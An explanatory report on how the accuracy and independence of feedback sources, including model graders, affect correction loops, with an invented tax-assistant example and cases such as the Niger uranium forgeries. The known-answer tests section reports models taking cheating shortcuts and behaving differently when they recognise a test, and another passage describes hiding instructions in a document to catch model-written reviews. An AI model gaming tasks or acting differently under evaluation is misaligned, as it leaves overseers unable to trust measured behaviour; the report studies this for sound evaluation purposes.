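# The quality and independence of feedback sources in correction loops

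## What a correction loop is and what it needs from its feedback

A correction loop is a cycle in which a person, group or machine produces something, gets feedback on it and revises it. Editing a manuscript, auditing accounts and debugging a program all follow this pattern. The *producer* is the party whose output is being corrected. A *source* is whatever supplies the feedback, such as a colleague, an instrument, a document, a test or another model. Language model researchers adopted the pattern from human learning. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) likens its methods to the human cycle of trial, error and correction, and *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides the process into an initial response, feedback and refinement.

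Doctors in mid-twentieth-century Britain sent large numbers of children to have their tonsils removed. In 1938 a committee of the Medical Research Council reported that many of these operations looked like a routine ritual with no particular reason or result. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) recounts that the report did not sway surgeons, who still believed in the 1940s that the operation benefited everyone. In this correction loop, the doctors were the producers and the report was the source of feedback, and the loop broke at the revision step.

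*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) describes four language models that wrote programs, received error messages and test failures, and tried again. Their success rates rose over successive rounds. Syntax errors and crashes often disappeared quickly, while logic errors tended to remain. One likely reason is that a crash report points to a line of code, whereas a failed test shows only that the result was wrong.

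From here on, this report uses the invented example of a team that maintains an assistant for answering income tax questions. Three model graders (language models that judge outputs, often called "LLM judges") score every answer, users leave ratings, and two accountants review a sample. The team uses all of this feedback to revise the assistant. It has plenty of feedback, but the value of that feedback depends on how accurate each source is and on whether the sources misjudge the same answers.

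Measuring a source's accuracy requires both the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it passes. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a grader that approves everything will have an overall accuracy of 90% but never catch a mistake.

### Noise and bias

Bias is a source's average error, and noise is the scatter of its errors around that average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker can predict where the next one will land, while a noisy team's shots scatter. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared.

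Suppose one of the tax team's graders scores answers out of 100, and its scores are 6 points too high on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 8 points. Its mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. If the grader scores each answer four times with independent noise and the team averages the scores, the noise term drops to 16 and the total to 52. Averaging more scores can't bring the total below 36, because it doesn't remove the 6-point bias.

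Noise is also easier to find than bias. Kahneman recommended a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same case to several interchangeable employees and compares their figures, without needing to know the right answer. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit showed a difference of about 55%. It would not have revealed a bias that all the underwriters shared, because a shared bias would not make their figures differ.

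Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, a count known as the effective number of sources. Averaging reduces their noise to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks much steadier than a single judge but is almost as biased.

Published methods for correcting errors in model graders' scores can miss a bias that all the graders share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the error in a panel's average score into random noise, which shrinks as the tester collects more data, and a judge-bias term, which depends only on how many graders take part. That term reaches zero once every grader in the pool has scored. But the paper measures each grader's bias against the pool's average, so the term leaves out any bias common to the whole pool.

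### Accuracy without independence

Two sources are independent if, once we know whether an answer is right, knowing that one source erred doesn't help predict whether the other did. The definition fixes the truth first because two good accountants usually agree simply by both being right, which is harmless. If each misses 20% of the wrong answers and their errors are independent, they will miss the same 4%, so missing the same 15% would mean that their errors are related.

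If a grader catches 80 of 100 wrong tax answers, a second grader that catches the same 80 adds nothing. A weaker source that catches half of all the errors, including half of those the first grader misses, brings the total to 90. This source may raise more false alarms, which is a drawback, but it is a more useful addition than the more accurate second grader.

Independence can fail in three places, and a safeguard against one failure may do nothing about the others.

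A feedback source may not be independent of the producer. If the assistant learned an outdated rule on home offices from a web page, a grader trained on the same page will probably approve the mistake. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a loop whose checker has a fixed set of blind errors, which it cannot detect and the loop cannot directly correct. In the paper's synthetic study, blind errors began at 33.4% of the total query mass and detectable ones at 10.3%. Correction reduced total error to 24.9%, below the initial blind share, because improvement on the detectable errors carried over to many of the blind ones, though most of the blind errors remained. New tools and perspectives help find errors that existing checks miss. NASA acknowledges in its software handbook that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, despite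 the work of its best engineers, and it credits such tools and perspectives with exposing more.

Feedback sources may depend on one another. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine a patient awaiting a diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have had similar training, read the same test results, or talked to each other. Any of these can produce matching diagnoses, and the match alone doesn't show which one did. The patient can get a new test if the doctors relied on the same results, or see a doctor from another school if they had similar training. To keep a conversation from influencing their diagnoses, the doctors can write down their opinions before they talk. Pilditch and colleagues add that lay people tend to overlook the redundancy in shared evidence but judge the effect of shared backgrounds somewhat better.

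A source may also depend on the interests of whoever it judges. An accountant whose contract the tax team renews each year has a reason to pass doubtful answers, however well trained the accountant is. Software engineers have long written rules about this for independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a separate team checks a system. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide that follows an international engineering standard, requires managerial, technical and financial independence, in reality and in perception. The managerial and financial requirements deal with interests, and the technical one deals with closeness to the producer. None of them addresses whether two reviewers make the same mistakes, presumably because the rules were written for a single outside reviewer.

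### When revision helps

Feedback can do damage as well as good, since a producer may abandon a right answer in response to it. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, *w* the share of wrong answers that the round fixes, and *c* the share of right answers that it spoils. The right answers that survive make up a(1 − c) of the total, and the repaired ones make up (1 − a)w. The new accuracy is

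a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) both use this identity, with different names for the two rates. The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any before-and-after record.

The accuracy of the feedback source affects both *w* and *c*. Suppose a grader flags 60% of the assistant's wrong answers and the assistant repairs half of those, so w = 0.3. Suppose the grader also flags 20% of the right answers and the assistant ruins half of those, so c = 0.1. At these rates, the feedback harms an assistant that starts at 90% accuracy. In every hundred answers, it keeps 81 of its 90 right ones and repairs 3 of its 10 wrong ones, ending at 84%. The same feedback helps an assistant that starts at 60%, which keeps 54 of its 60 right answers and repairs 12 of its 40 wrong ones, ending at 66%.

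Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*w* exceeds *ac*, where *a* is the producer's initial accuracy, *w* is the share of wrong answers the loop corrects, and *c* is the share of right answers it spoils. So *w* must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as large as *c*. Reitich points out that this multiplier rises steeply, from 3 for a producer at 75% accuracy to 19 for one at 95%. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one in nineteen right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

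One of the loops Zhang measured fell short in this way. Llama-3.1-70B, a model with downloadable weights, reconsidered its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, 2,921 of which it had answered correctly. It fixed 122 of its 349 errors (35%) and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones (5.4%). Although the first rate was far higher than the second, the score fell by 1.1 points, because the model would have had to fix about 46% of its errors to break even.

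The rates also depend on which model revises and which one supplies the help. Reitich gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems and let each see the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones after seeing Mistral's solutions, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled 10 after seeing Llama's, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The different starting accuracies explain part of the contrast, but both rates also changed because Llama was the better source. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material from a second model. So a team cannot measure *w* and *c* once and apply them to a loop with different inputs.

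The total number of right answers doesn't show how many errors a revision fixed and how many right answers it spoiled. If the total falls from 90 out of 100 to 84, the revision may have fixed no errors and spoiled 6 right answers, or fixed all 10 errors and spoiled 16. The two cases need different repairs, and telling them apart requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

If *w* and *c* stay constant, the effect of further rounds follows. Accuracy stops moving when each round spoils as many answers as it fixes, that is, when ac = (1 − a)w. Solving for *a* gives

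a = w/(w + c).

With w = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the resting point is 75%, and each round multiplies the distance to it by 1 − w − c = 0.6.

| Round | Producer starting at 90% | Producer starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 69.6% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Long run | 75% | 75% |

The resting point, w/(w + c), does not depend on the starting accuracy. Another round raises accuracy for a producer below that point and lowers it for a producer above it. For the assistant at 90%, the best number of unconditional rounds with this feedback is zero. If the loop never spoils a right answer (c = 0) and w is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%.

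Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round, and the resulting predictions closely matched five actual rounds. The models reconsidered their own answers without outside feedback, so the curve may fit less closely when outside feedback is used.

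There is reason to doubt that the rates are constant in general. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in the set-up or logic of a problem, and struggle to repair them without outside guidance. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, the stronger model. If that pattern is general, *w* tends to fall as *a* rises, and good producers face a harder test than the formula with a fixed *w* implies. *w* could also fall within a single loop as the easy faults are fixed first.

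### Several reviewers and the Condorcet jury theorem

A natural way to improve feedback is to use several sources and follow the majority. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group voting between two options. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are, then the chance that the majority is right grows with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty.

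A majority vote's accuracy depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each reviewer is. Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, and two of the reviewers are redundant. If each of the three possible pairs errs together on a separate 10% of the questions, each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. If their errors never overlap, the majority is always right.

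Reviewers who never influence one another can still make the same errors through common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a noisy room. Keeping them apart therefore does not secure the independence that the theorem needs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine model graders judged the same items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their votes were independent.

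One reply is to apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances, since voters who share a misleading document may still err independently given that document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters do better than a coin toss in every circumstance.

Suppose that 80% of the tax team's questions are ordinary and each reviewer gets 95% of them right. The other 20% involve a rule that the standard guidance misstates, and each reviewer gets only 20% of those right. Within each group of questions, the reviewers err independently. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is now right only 81.5% of the time. As more reviewers of the same kind are added, the panel's accuracy falls back towards 80%, because it becomes almost always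 right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the others.

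## Tracing each piece of feedback to its origin

When reviewers all rely on the same misstated rule, their shared mistake looks like ordinary agreement. To find the cause, someone has to draw a *source map*, a diagram that traces each piece of feedback to the evidence, people and training behind it.

### Drawing the map

Whoever runs the loop can draw the map in five steps.

1. List every source whose feedback can change the output, including informal ones such as a manager's remarks.
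2. Write down what each source saw when it gave its verdict. For an accountant, this might be the answer and a tax guide. For a model grader, it is everything in the prompt, including any reference answer.
3. Write down whom each source heard from beforehand. A reviewer who can read earlier comments on the form has heard from their writers, and a grader that receives another grader's score is in the same position.
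4. Write down how each source learned to judge. For a person, this means schooling and past employers. For a model, it means the underlying model, the training data and whoever labelled that data.
5. Follow each entry further back until it reaches something that another person could check directly, such as a statute, a measurement or a test run. Then mark every item that appears behind more than one source.

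An example from Pilditch and colleagues shows why the last step matters. Danny forecasts a storm after talking to Alex and Jessie. Danny's forecast draws on two pieces of evidence if Alex and Jessie had separate grounds for expecting a storm, but only one if they both heard the same weather report. The forecast may sound the same either way, and Danny may not know which is true. In a large social network, nobody can map all the connections, because people don't know who has talked to whom beyond their own contacts. But most correction loops are small enough for the owner to ask each source what their view is based on.

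Records are better evidence than memory. A saved prompt shows exactly what a grader received, while a reviewer may forget having glanced at a colleague's note. Drawing a separate map of sources for each kind of question also helps, because two reviewers may look up legal rules in the same guide but do their calculations separately.

### Three structures, one correlation

The two doctors in Pilditch and colleagues' example might agree because they relied on the same evidence, conferred with each other or share a background. You can't tell from a correlation between two sources' errors which of these caused it.

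Suppose two reviewers check the same 900 wrong tax answers, and each misses 180. If their errors were independent, they would have about 36 misses in common. Instead, they have 108. Each of the structures can produce exactly these figures.

- **Shared evidence.** The reviewers use an answer sheet that is wrong on 100 of the questions, and both miss all 100. On the other 800, each independently misses 10%, which adds 80 misses apiece and 8 in common.
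- **Conferring.** One reviewer copies the other's verdict on half of the answers. The 450 copied verdicts include 90 misses, which both reviewers share. On the other 450, they work alone and happen to miss the same 18.
- **Shared background.** Both reviewers took a course that skipped foreign income. They each independently miss 60% of the 300 answers on that subject, which makes 180 misses apiece and 108 in common. They miss nothing else.

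The structures give different results when the team changes something. The table shows the number of wrong answers that both reviewers would miss after each change. These numbers hold if any replacement reviewer works under the same conditions and also misses 20% of the answers, with no special weakness on foreign income.

| Cause of the overlap | Correct the answer sheet | Stop the reviewers conferring | Replace one with someone trained elsewhere |
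|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | 9 | 108 | 108 |
| Conferring | 108 | 36 | 108 |
| Shared background | 108 | 108 | 36 |

A team that knows only the correlation has to guess which of the three changes to make, and two of them won't reduce the overlap. The structures often occur together, so one change may remove only part of the overlap.

### The Niger uranium documents

Circular reporting happens when one report reaches a reader through several channels and so appears to be independently confirmed. In one well-documented case, the CIA's Directorate of Operations reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. On 5 February 2002 it issued a second report, with what it described as the verbatim text of the agreement. Both reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, which press accounts widely identified as Italy's, according to the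 Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

On 12 February 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote a paper based on the CIA's second report. The paper stated that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a lightly processed form of uranium. The DIA had no separate evidence of the sale, and its paper did not assess whether the reporting was credible. This was the first time the claim appeared to have two origins, because two agencies had now reported it.

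The Vice President read the DIA's paper and asked the CIA for its view. The CIA's analysts replied that the information came only from a foreign service and lacked crucial details, so at that point the claim's origin was still reported with it.

Analysts also had evidence from other sources, but it concerned other events. Reporting from 1999 showed that an Iraqi ambassador was planning a visit to Niger. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former American ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger, where a former prime minister said he knew of no uranium contract. He did recall a businessman urging him in 1999 to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, but he had let the matter drop. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in its *Niger Conclusions* that Wilson's trip changed no analyst's assessment. Most thought it made the original reports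 more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. The visit and the conversation might suggest Iraq was interested in uranium, but neither was evidence that Niger had signed an agreement.

The claim then lost its details. In October 2002 a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, which the Senate committee later judged an overstatement. The President did not mention uranium in his Cincinnati speech on 7 October. According to the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the CIA suggested that same day that a White House paper "generalize" its wording to say that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. That wording left out the seller, the tonnage and the foreign service, so a reader could not trace the claim to the report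 it came from.

Two days later, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents that could have passed for fresh confirmation of the supposed sale. State Department analysts warned that month that the papers might not be genuine, but the CIA's Iraq analysts did not obtain copies for several months. The President said in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 that the British government had learned of Iraq's attempts to buy African uranium.

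The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the documents were forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. They contained forged signatures and an out-of-date legal reference, and one mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then agreed, and concluded that the foreign service's original reports were based on the same forgeries. So the documents that surfaced in October were the source of the claim they seemed to confirm. The CIA recalled the reports in April 2003. By the time the Senate committee reported in 2004, neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction outside its own agency.

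*Statement From CIA Director George Tenet On Niger* points out that African uranium was not among the six reasons that the joint assessment's key judgments gave for thinking that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The uranium claim mattered more to the Department of Energy, whose experts rejected the main argument, about some aluminium tubes, but reached the same conclusion partly because of the Niger reports. Because the department had rejected the main argument, its agreement with the other agencies looked independent, but one of its grounds was a forgery.

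The British statement may have had independent sources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, a British inquiry under Lord Butler found that the government had credible intelligence from "several different sources" that Iraqi officials had sought uranium from Niger in 1999. By June 2003, however, the CIA no longer believed there was enough reporting apart from the forgeries to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. A source map of the case therefore needs one line for the claim that Niger agreed to sell uranium, which traces back to the forgeries, and another for the claim that Iraq tried to buy it, on which the two governments disagreed.

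### Why repetition persuades

The intelligence analysts had to work to find the common origin, but repetition can also sway people when the origin is in plain view. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave three groups of 80 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. The first group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones, each citing a different expert. The second read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The third read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

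Citing four experts raised the average rating by 15 points compared with the group that read two articles, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The readers had noticed whom the articles cited, since they could pick the experts' names from a list of ten at well above chance. The ratings followed the same pattern among readers who picked every name correctly.

These readers have a reasonable defence, because journalists choose whom to quote, and if four of them choose the same economist, she may know the subject best. Yousif and colleagues tested this by replacing the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax policy, since students lack the expertise to vet an economist. They also put the same six facts in every favourable essay, so that reading more essays added no information. The result barely changed, with a rise of 12 points for several sources and 11 for one source repeated.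 This weakens the defence but doesn't rule it out, because readers might still assume that the students had all picked the most persuasive source they could find.

Many people believe in principle that separate evidence is better than repetition. In another of the experiments, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable, and only 16% preferred articles with the same source. Among those who preferred separate sources, the rise was 20 points for several experts and 14 for one. Yousif and colleagues count this as the same illusion because the six-point gap was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 40 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

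People discounted repetition when the claim was about something a witness could simply see. When the articles reported a bear on a school campus, belief rose by 23 points if they cited several witnesses, but by only 4 if they cited the same witness repeatedly. Readers seem to understand that retelling a sighting doesn't add a witness. They have more trouble with expert opinion, where it is less obvious what each expert has looked at.

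Later work suggests that it helps to spell out that sources are independent. In experiments led by Saoirse Connor Desai at the University of New South Wales, readers who learned that the experts had used different data and methods found several experts more convincing than one expert repeated. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) also describes a test in which 200 people read invented tweets about election polls. They gave more weight to several pollsters than to one when it was clear that the pollsters had gathered their data separately. A follow-up with 365 people had the same result, although participants still gave the repeated poll some extra weight.

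The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Confidence rose at first whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. After about four favourable posts, it levelled off for the repeated expert but kept rising for the different experts. A second experiment with posts against the crops had a similar result. Both experiments used a single topic on which few people hold strong views, so the levelling-off point may differ for other topics. The levelling-off also offers little protection to a team with three graders and two accountants, which will rarely see ten verdicts on one answer.

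People can prefer an independent source without giving its report more weight. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. An expert named Eric reported arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not. The experiment also varied whether the new experts worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence and whether they agreed with him. Most participants preferred Jimmy, except when both experts came from different companies and used different evidence. Yet Jimmy's report changed their beliefs about the fire no more than Robert's did. This may be partly because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine not having seen it.

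For people running correction loops, these results favour showing the origin beside each verdict over telling reviewers to watch for repetition. A summary such as "three graders approved, all using the March answer sheet" lets readers see that the approvals share a source when they count them. How much weight those verdicts should still get has to be calculated separately.

### Human feedback that a model wrote

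A source map may list feedback as human when a language model wrote it. A crowd worker paid per item can paste each task into a chatbot and submit the reply, and so can an expert reviewer in a hurry. That feedback has the model's blind spots, and if one of the graders also runs on the same model, the loop is using one source twice.

Reviewers who copy a model's verdicts do particular harm when a team uses human verdicts to check its graders. Suppose a grader agrees with people's own verdicts 80% of the time, but a fifth of the verdicts recorded as human are copies of what the grader's underlying model would say. The measured agreement will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84%. This overstates how often the grader agrees with people, and the error grows as more reviewers use the model.

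A team can estimate how much of its human feedback a model wrote by running the comments through a detector and correcting for the detector's mistakes. It first needs two sets of comments with known authors: some that people wrote before chatbots were available, and some that the team has generated itself. Suppose the detector flags 4% of the human comments and 79% of the generated ones. If it then flags 95 of 500 new comments, or 19%, the estimated share that a model wrote is

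(19 − 4) / (79 − 4) = 20%.

That makes 100 model-written comments. The detector caught 79 of them and also flagged 16 comments that people wrote. About one in six flagged comments was therefore written by a person, so the method is much better suited to estimating a total than to confronting an individual. The estimate will be too low if reviewers edit the model's text in ways that the team's generated samples did not include.

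Another method is to hide text in the document under review that instructs a model to use an unusual phrase. A review that contains the phrase almost certainly came from a model that was given the file. Counting these reviews gives a minimum for the number written by models, since it misses reviewers who paste in only part of the document or delete the phrase.

Both methods detect who wrote the words, but a source map needs to show who made the judgment. A reviewer may reach a verdict alone and use a chatbot only to tidy the English, in which case the judgment is still human. Another may ask a chatbot whether the answer is right and retype its reply, which a detector could miss. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they open any other tool is a more direct way to establish who made the judgment, although it depends on their honesty.

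### The tax team's source map

The tax team goes through its saved prompts, interviews its two accountants and fills in the following table.

| Source | What it saw | Whom it heard from | Training or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | The answer and the team's answer sheet | Nobody | Same underlying model as the assistant |
| Grader B | The answer and the team's answer sheet | Nobody | Newer version of grader A's model |
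| Grader C | The answer and the team's answer sheet | Nobody | Another developer's model, with undisclosed training data |
| Senior accountant | The answer and a printed tax guide | Nobody | Wrote the answer sheet from the same guide |
| Junior accountant | The answer | The senior accountant's notes and a chatbot that runs on grader A's model | Learned the job from the senior accountant |
| Users | The answer | A "checked" badge that appears when the graders approve | Mostly no tax training |

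The printed guide gives an outdated rule on home offices. For a question about that rule, the map looks like this:

```
printed guide → answer sheet → graders A, B and C → "checked" badge → users
printed guide → senior accountant → review notes → junior accountant
```

If the assistant repeats the outdated rule, all six sources may approve, and every approval would trace back to the guide. The table contains all three structures. The graders share evidence, the junior accountant confers with the senior one, and graders A and B share a background with each other and with the assistant. Replacing graders A and B with models from two other developers would address the shared background but not the home-office mistake, because the new graders would read the same answer sheet. Checking the sheet against current law would fix the mistake for all three graders.

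The origins are different for a question that depends on arithmetic. The answer sheet has no worked sums, so each grader does its own calculation, and the senior accountant uses a spreadsheet. The junior accountant usually accepts the senior's total, and the users rarely check it. The six sources lead back to three origins: the model behind graders A and B, the model behind grader C, and the spreadsheet.

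Grader C's developer has not disclosed its training data, so the team can't tell whether grader C learned from the same web pages as the assistant. The team draws this uncertain link as a dotted line and can find out whether it matters only by comparing the two models' mistakes.

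## Testing the accuracy of a single source

A complete source map doesn't show how often each source is right. Before measuring that, the tax team can check whether the source ever had a chance to learn the job.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading it. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses the story to illustrate a *wicked* learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgment behind it.

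Hogarth and colleagues distinguish kind from wicked learning environments by comparing the setting where a person learns something with the setting where the person applies it. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a manager who has learned from past hires how a test score relates to job performance and now uses the test on new applicants. The table includes an equivalent example for a tax reviewer.

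| How the two settings compare | Hiring manager | Tax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| They match, apart from random error (kind) | The score predicts performance, though imperfectly | Learned on questions like today's, with occasional random mistakes in the marking |
| Some cases are missing from the learning setting (wicked) | Never sees how low scorers would have performed, because the firm didn't hire them | Hears back only about the answers it flagged |
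| Some cases no longer occur (wicked) | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Learned rules that have since lapsed |
| Something distorted the outcomes (wicked) | New hires got excellent mentors, so they did well whatever their score | Users rate an answer highly because it carries a "checked" badge |
| They have nothing in common (wicked) | Judges applicants by their looks | Judges answers by how fluent they are |

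Experience helps average out random error, but it may not help at all with a systematic mismatch between the setting where a reviewer learns and the setting where they apply what they learned. People also tend to assume that the two settings match, so a reviewer in a mismatched, or "wicked", environment may not know that anything is wrong.

A team can easily create the situation in the second row of the table by accident. Suppose an accountant reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. A specialist rechecks only the flagged answers and tells her that 80% of her flags were justified. A much better reviewer of the same answers, who flags 92 wrong ones and 23 right ones, would also be told 80%. Neither accountant learns how many errors she missed. If the specialist also checked a random 100 of the answers each accountant passed, about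 six of the first accountant's and about one of the second's would be wrong.

The team can restrict its own experience in the same way. If it drops a grader after a bad first week, it will never see the later results that might have shown that the week was bad luck. Hogarth and colleagues list this as the "hot stove" effect.

Daniel Kahneman, known for studying experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein, known for studying the skill of firefighters, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain stable relationships between the cues an expert can see and what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that someone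 can be skilled at one part of a job but not another. For example, an auditor may be good with accounts receivable but bad at sensing fraud.

The tax team should therefore consider each type of question separately. An accountant who files simple returns every spring learns within weeks if the tax office rejects one, but advice on a foreign trust may go untested for years unless the client is audited. The two conditions concern intuition, so they matter less when the accountant calculates an answer in a spreadsheet. The team can use them to choose what to test first, but it still needs to do the testing.

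### Known-answer tests

The direct way to measure a source's accuracy is to give it answers that the team already knows are right or wrong. The test needs both kinds so that the team can measure the source's pass rate on right answers and its flag rate on wrong ones separately. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, 200 random answers will contain only about 20 wrong ones, so the team will usually have to plant more, for instance by replacing the current income threshold with last year's. The assistant's real past mistakes are better where they exist, because planted errors may be easier to spot and so make the source look stricter than it is.

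The answer key and the source being tested need to have different origins. If the team copied its key from the printed guide with the outdated home-office rule, a grader that repeats the rule would be marked correct.

The source also shouldn't be able to tell test items from live ones. Airport security software achieves this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Ideally, planted errors are about as rare as real ones, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. But this makes the test slow, since a reviewer must check 1,000 answers to see 100 planted errors if one answer in ten contains one.

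For model graders, blind insertion means giving test items the same prompt, format and queue as live answers. Some models act differently when they know they are being tested. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

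Models can also work out that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs of this awareness, connected to something the model did, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Both figures are for models carrying out tasks, so awareness of a test might change a grader's verdicts more or less than it changed these models' behaviour.

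A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a grader misses errors. If a grader passes 10 of 20 planted errors, its long-run false pass rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If it passes 50 of 100, the range is 40% to 60%, and narrowing that to 45% to 55% takes 400 planted errors. A perfect result on a small test is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader that misses 14% of errors will still catch all 20 in a 20-error test about 5% of the time.

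### Correcting a raw score for known error rates

Suppose testing shows that one of the tax team's graders passes 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the assistant gives 300 answers and 200 are right, the grader will pass 190 right answers and 50 wrong ones. That is 240 passes, a raw score of 80%, although the assistant's true accuracy is 67%.

The team can run this reasoning backwards. The raw pass rate is a mixture of the grader's two pass rates, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers. Solving for the share of right answers gives

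true rate = (raw pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate).

If a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, a raw score of 80% gives a corrected score of (80 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) uses the same correction and adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the raw score and the grader's two rates.

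The formula also shows that this grader's raw score overstates the assistant's accuracy when the accuracy is below 91% and understates it when it is above 91%. If the assistant's accuracy rises by 10 points, the raw score rises by only 4.5. Apart from sampling noise, the raw score should stay between 50% and 95%, so a score of 97% would suggest that at least one of the two rates is wrong.

Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the rates. This table shows the uncertainty from the false pass rate alone, assuming the 95% true pass rate is exact.

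| Planted errors tested | Plausible false pass rate | What a raw score of 80% could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% | 40–77% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 57–73% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 63–70% |

A single pair of rates is too crude if, for example, a grader is more lenient towards long answers. In that case, Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's rates separately for each range of lengths, correct each group and then average the results.

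### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the score is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The grader scores a whole batch of answers, and people label a random sample of them. The team subtracts the human pass rate on that sample from the grader's pass rate on the same sample, then subtracts the difference from the grader's score for the batch.

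Suppose the grader passes 80% of several thousand answers. In a random sample of 300, the accountants find 200 right and the grader passes 240, so the grader's pass rate is 13.3 points too high. The corrected score is 80 − 13.3 = 66.7%, the same as before.

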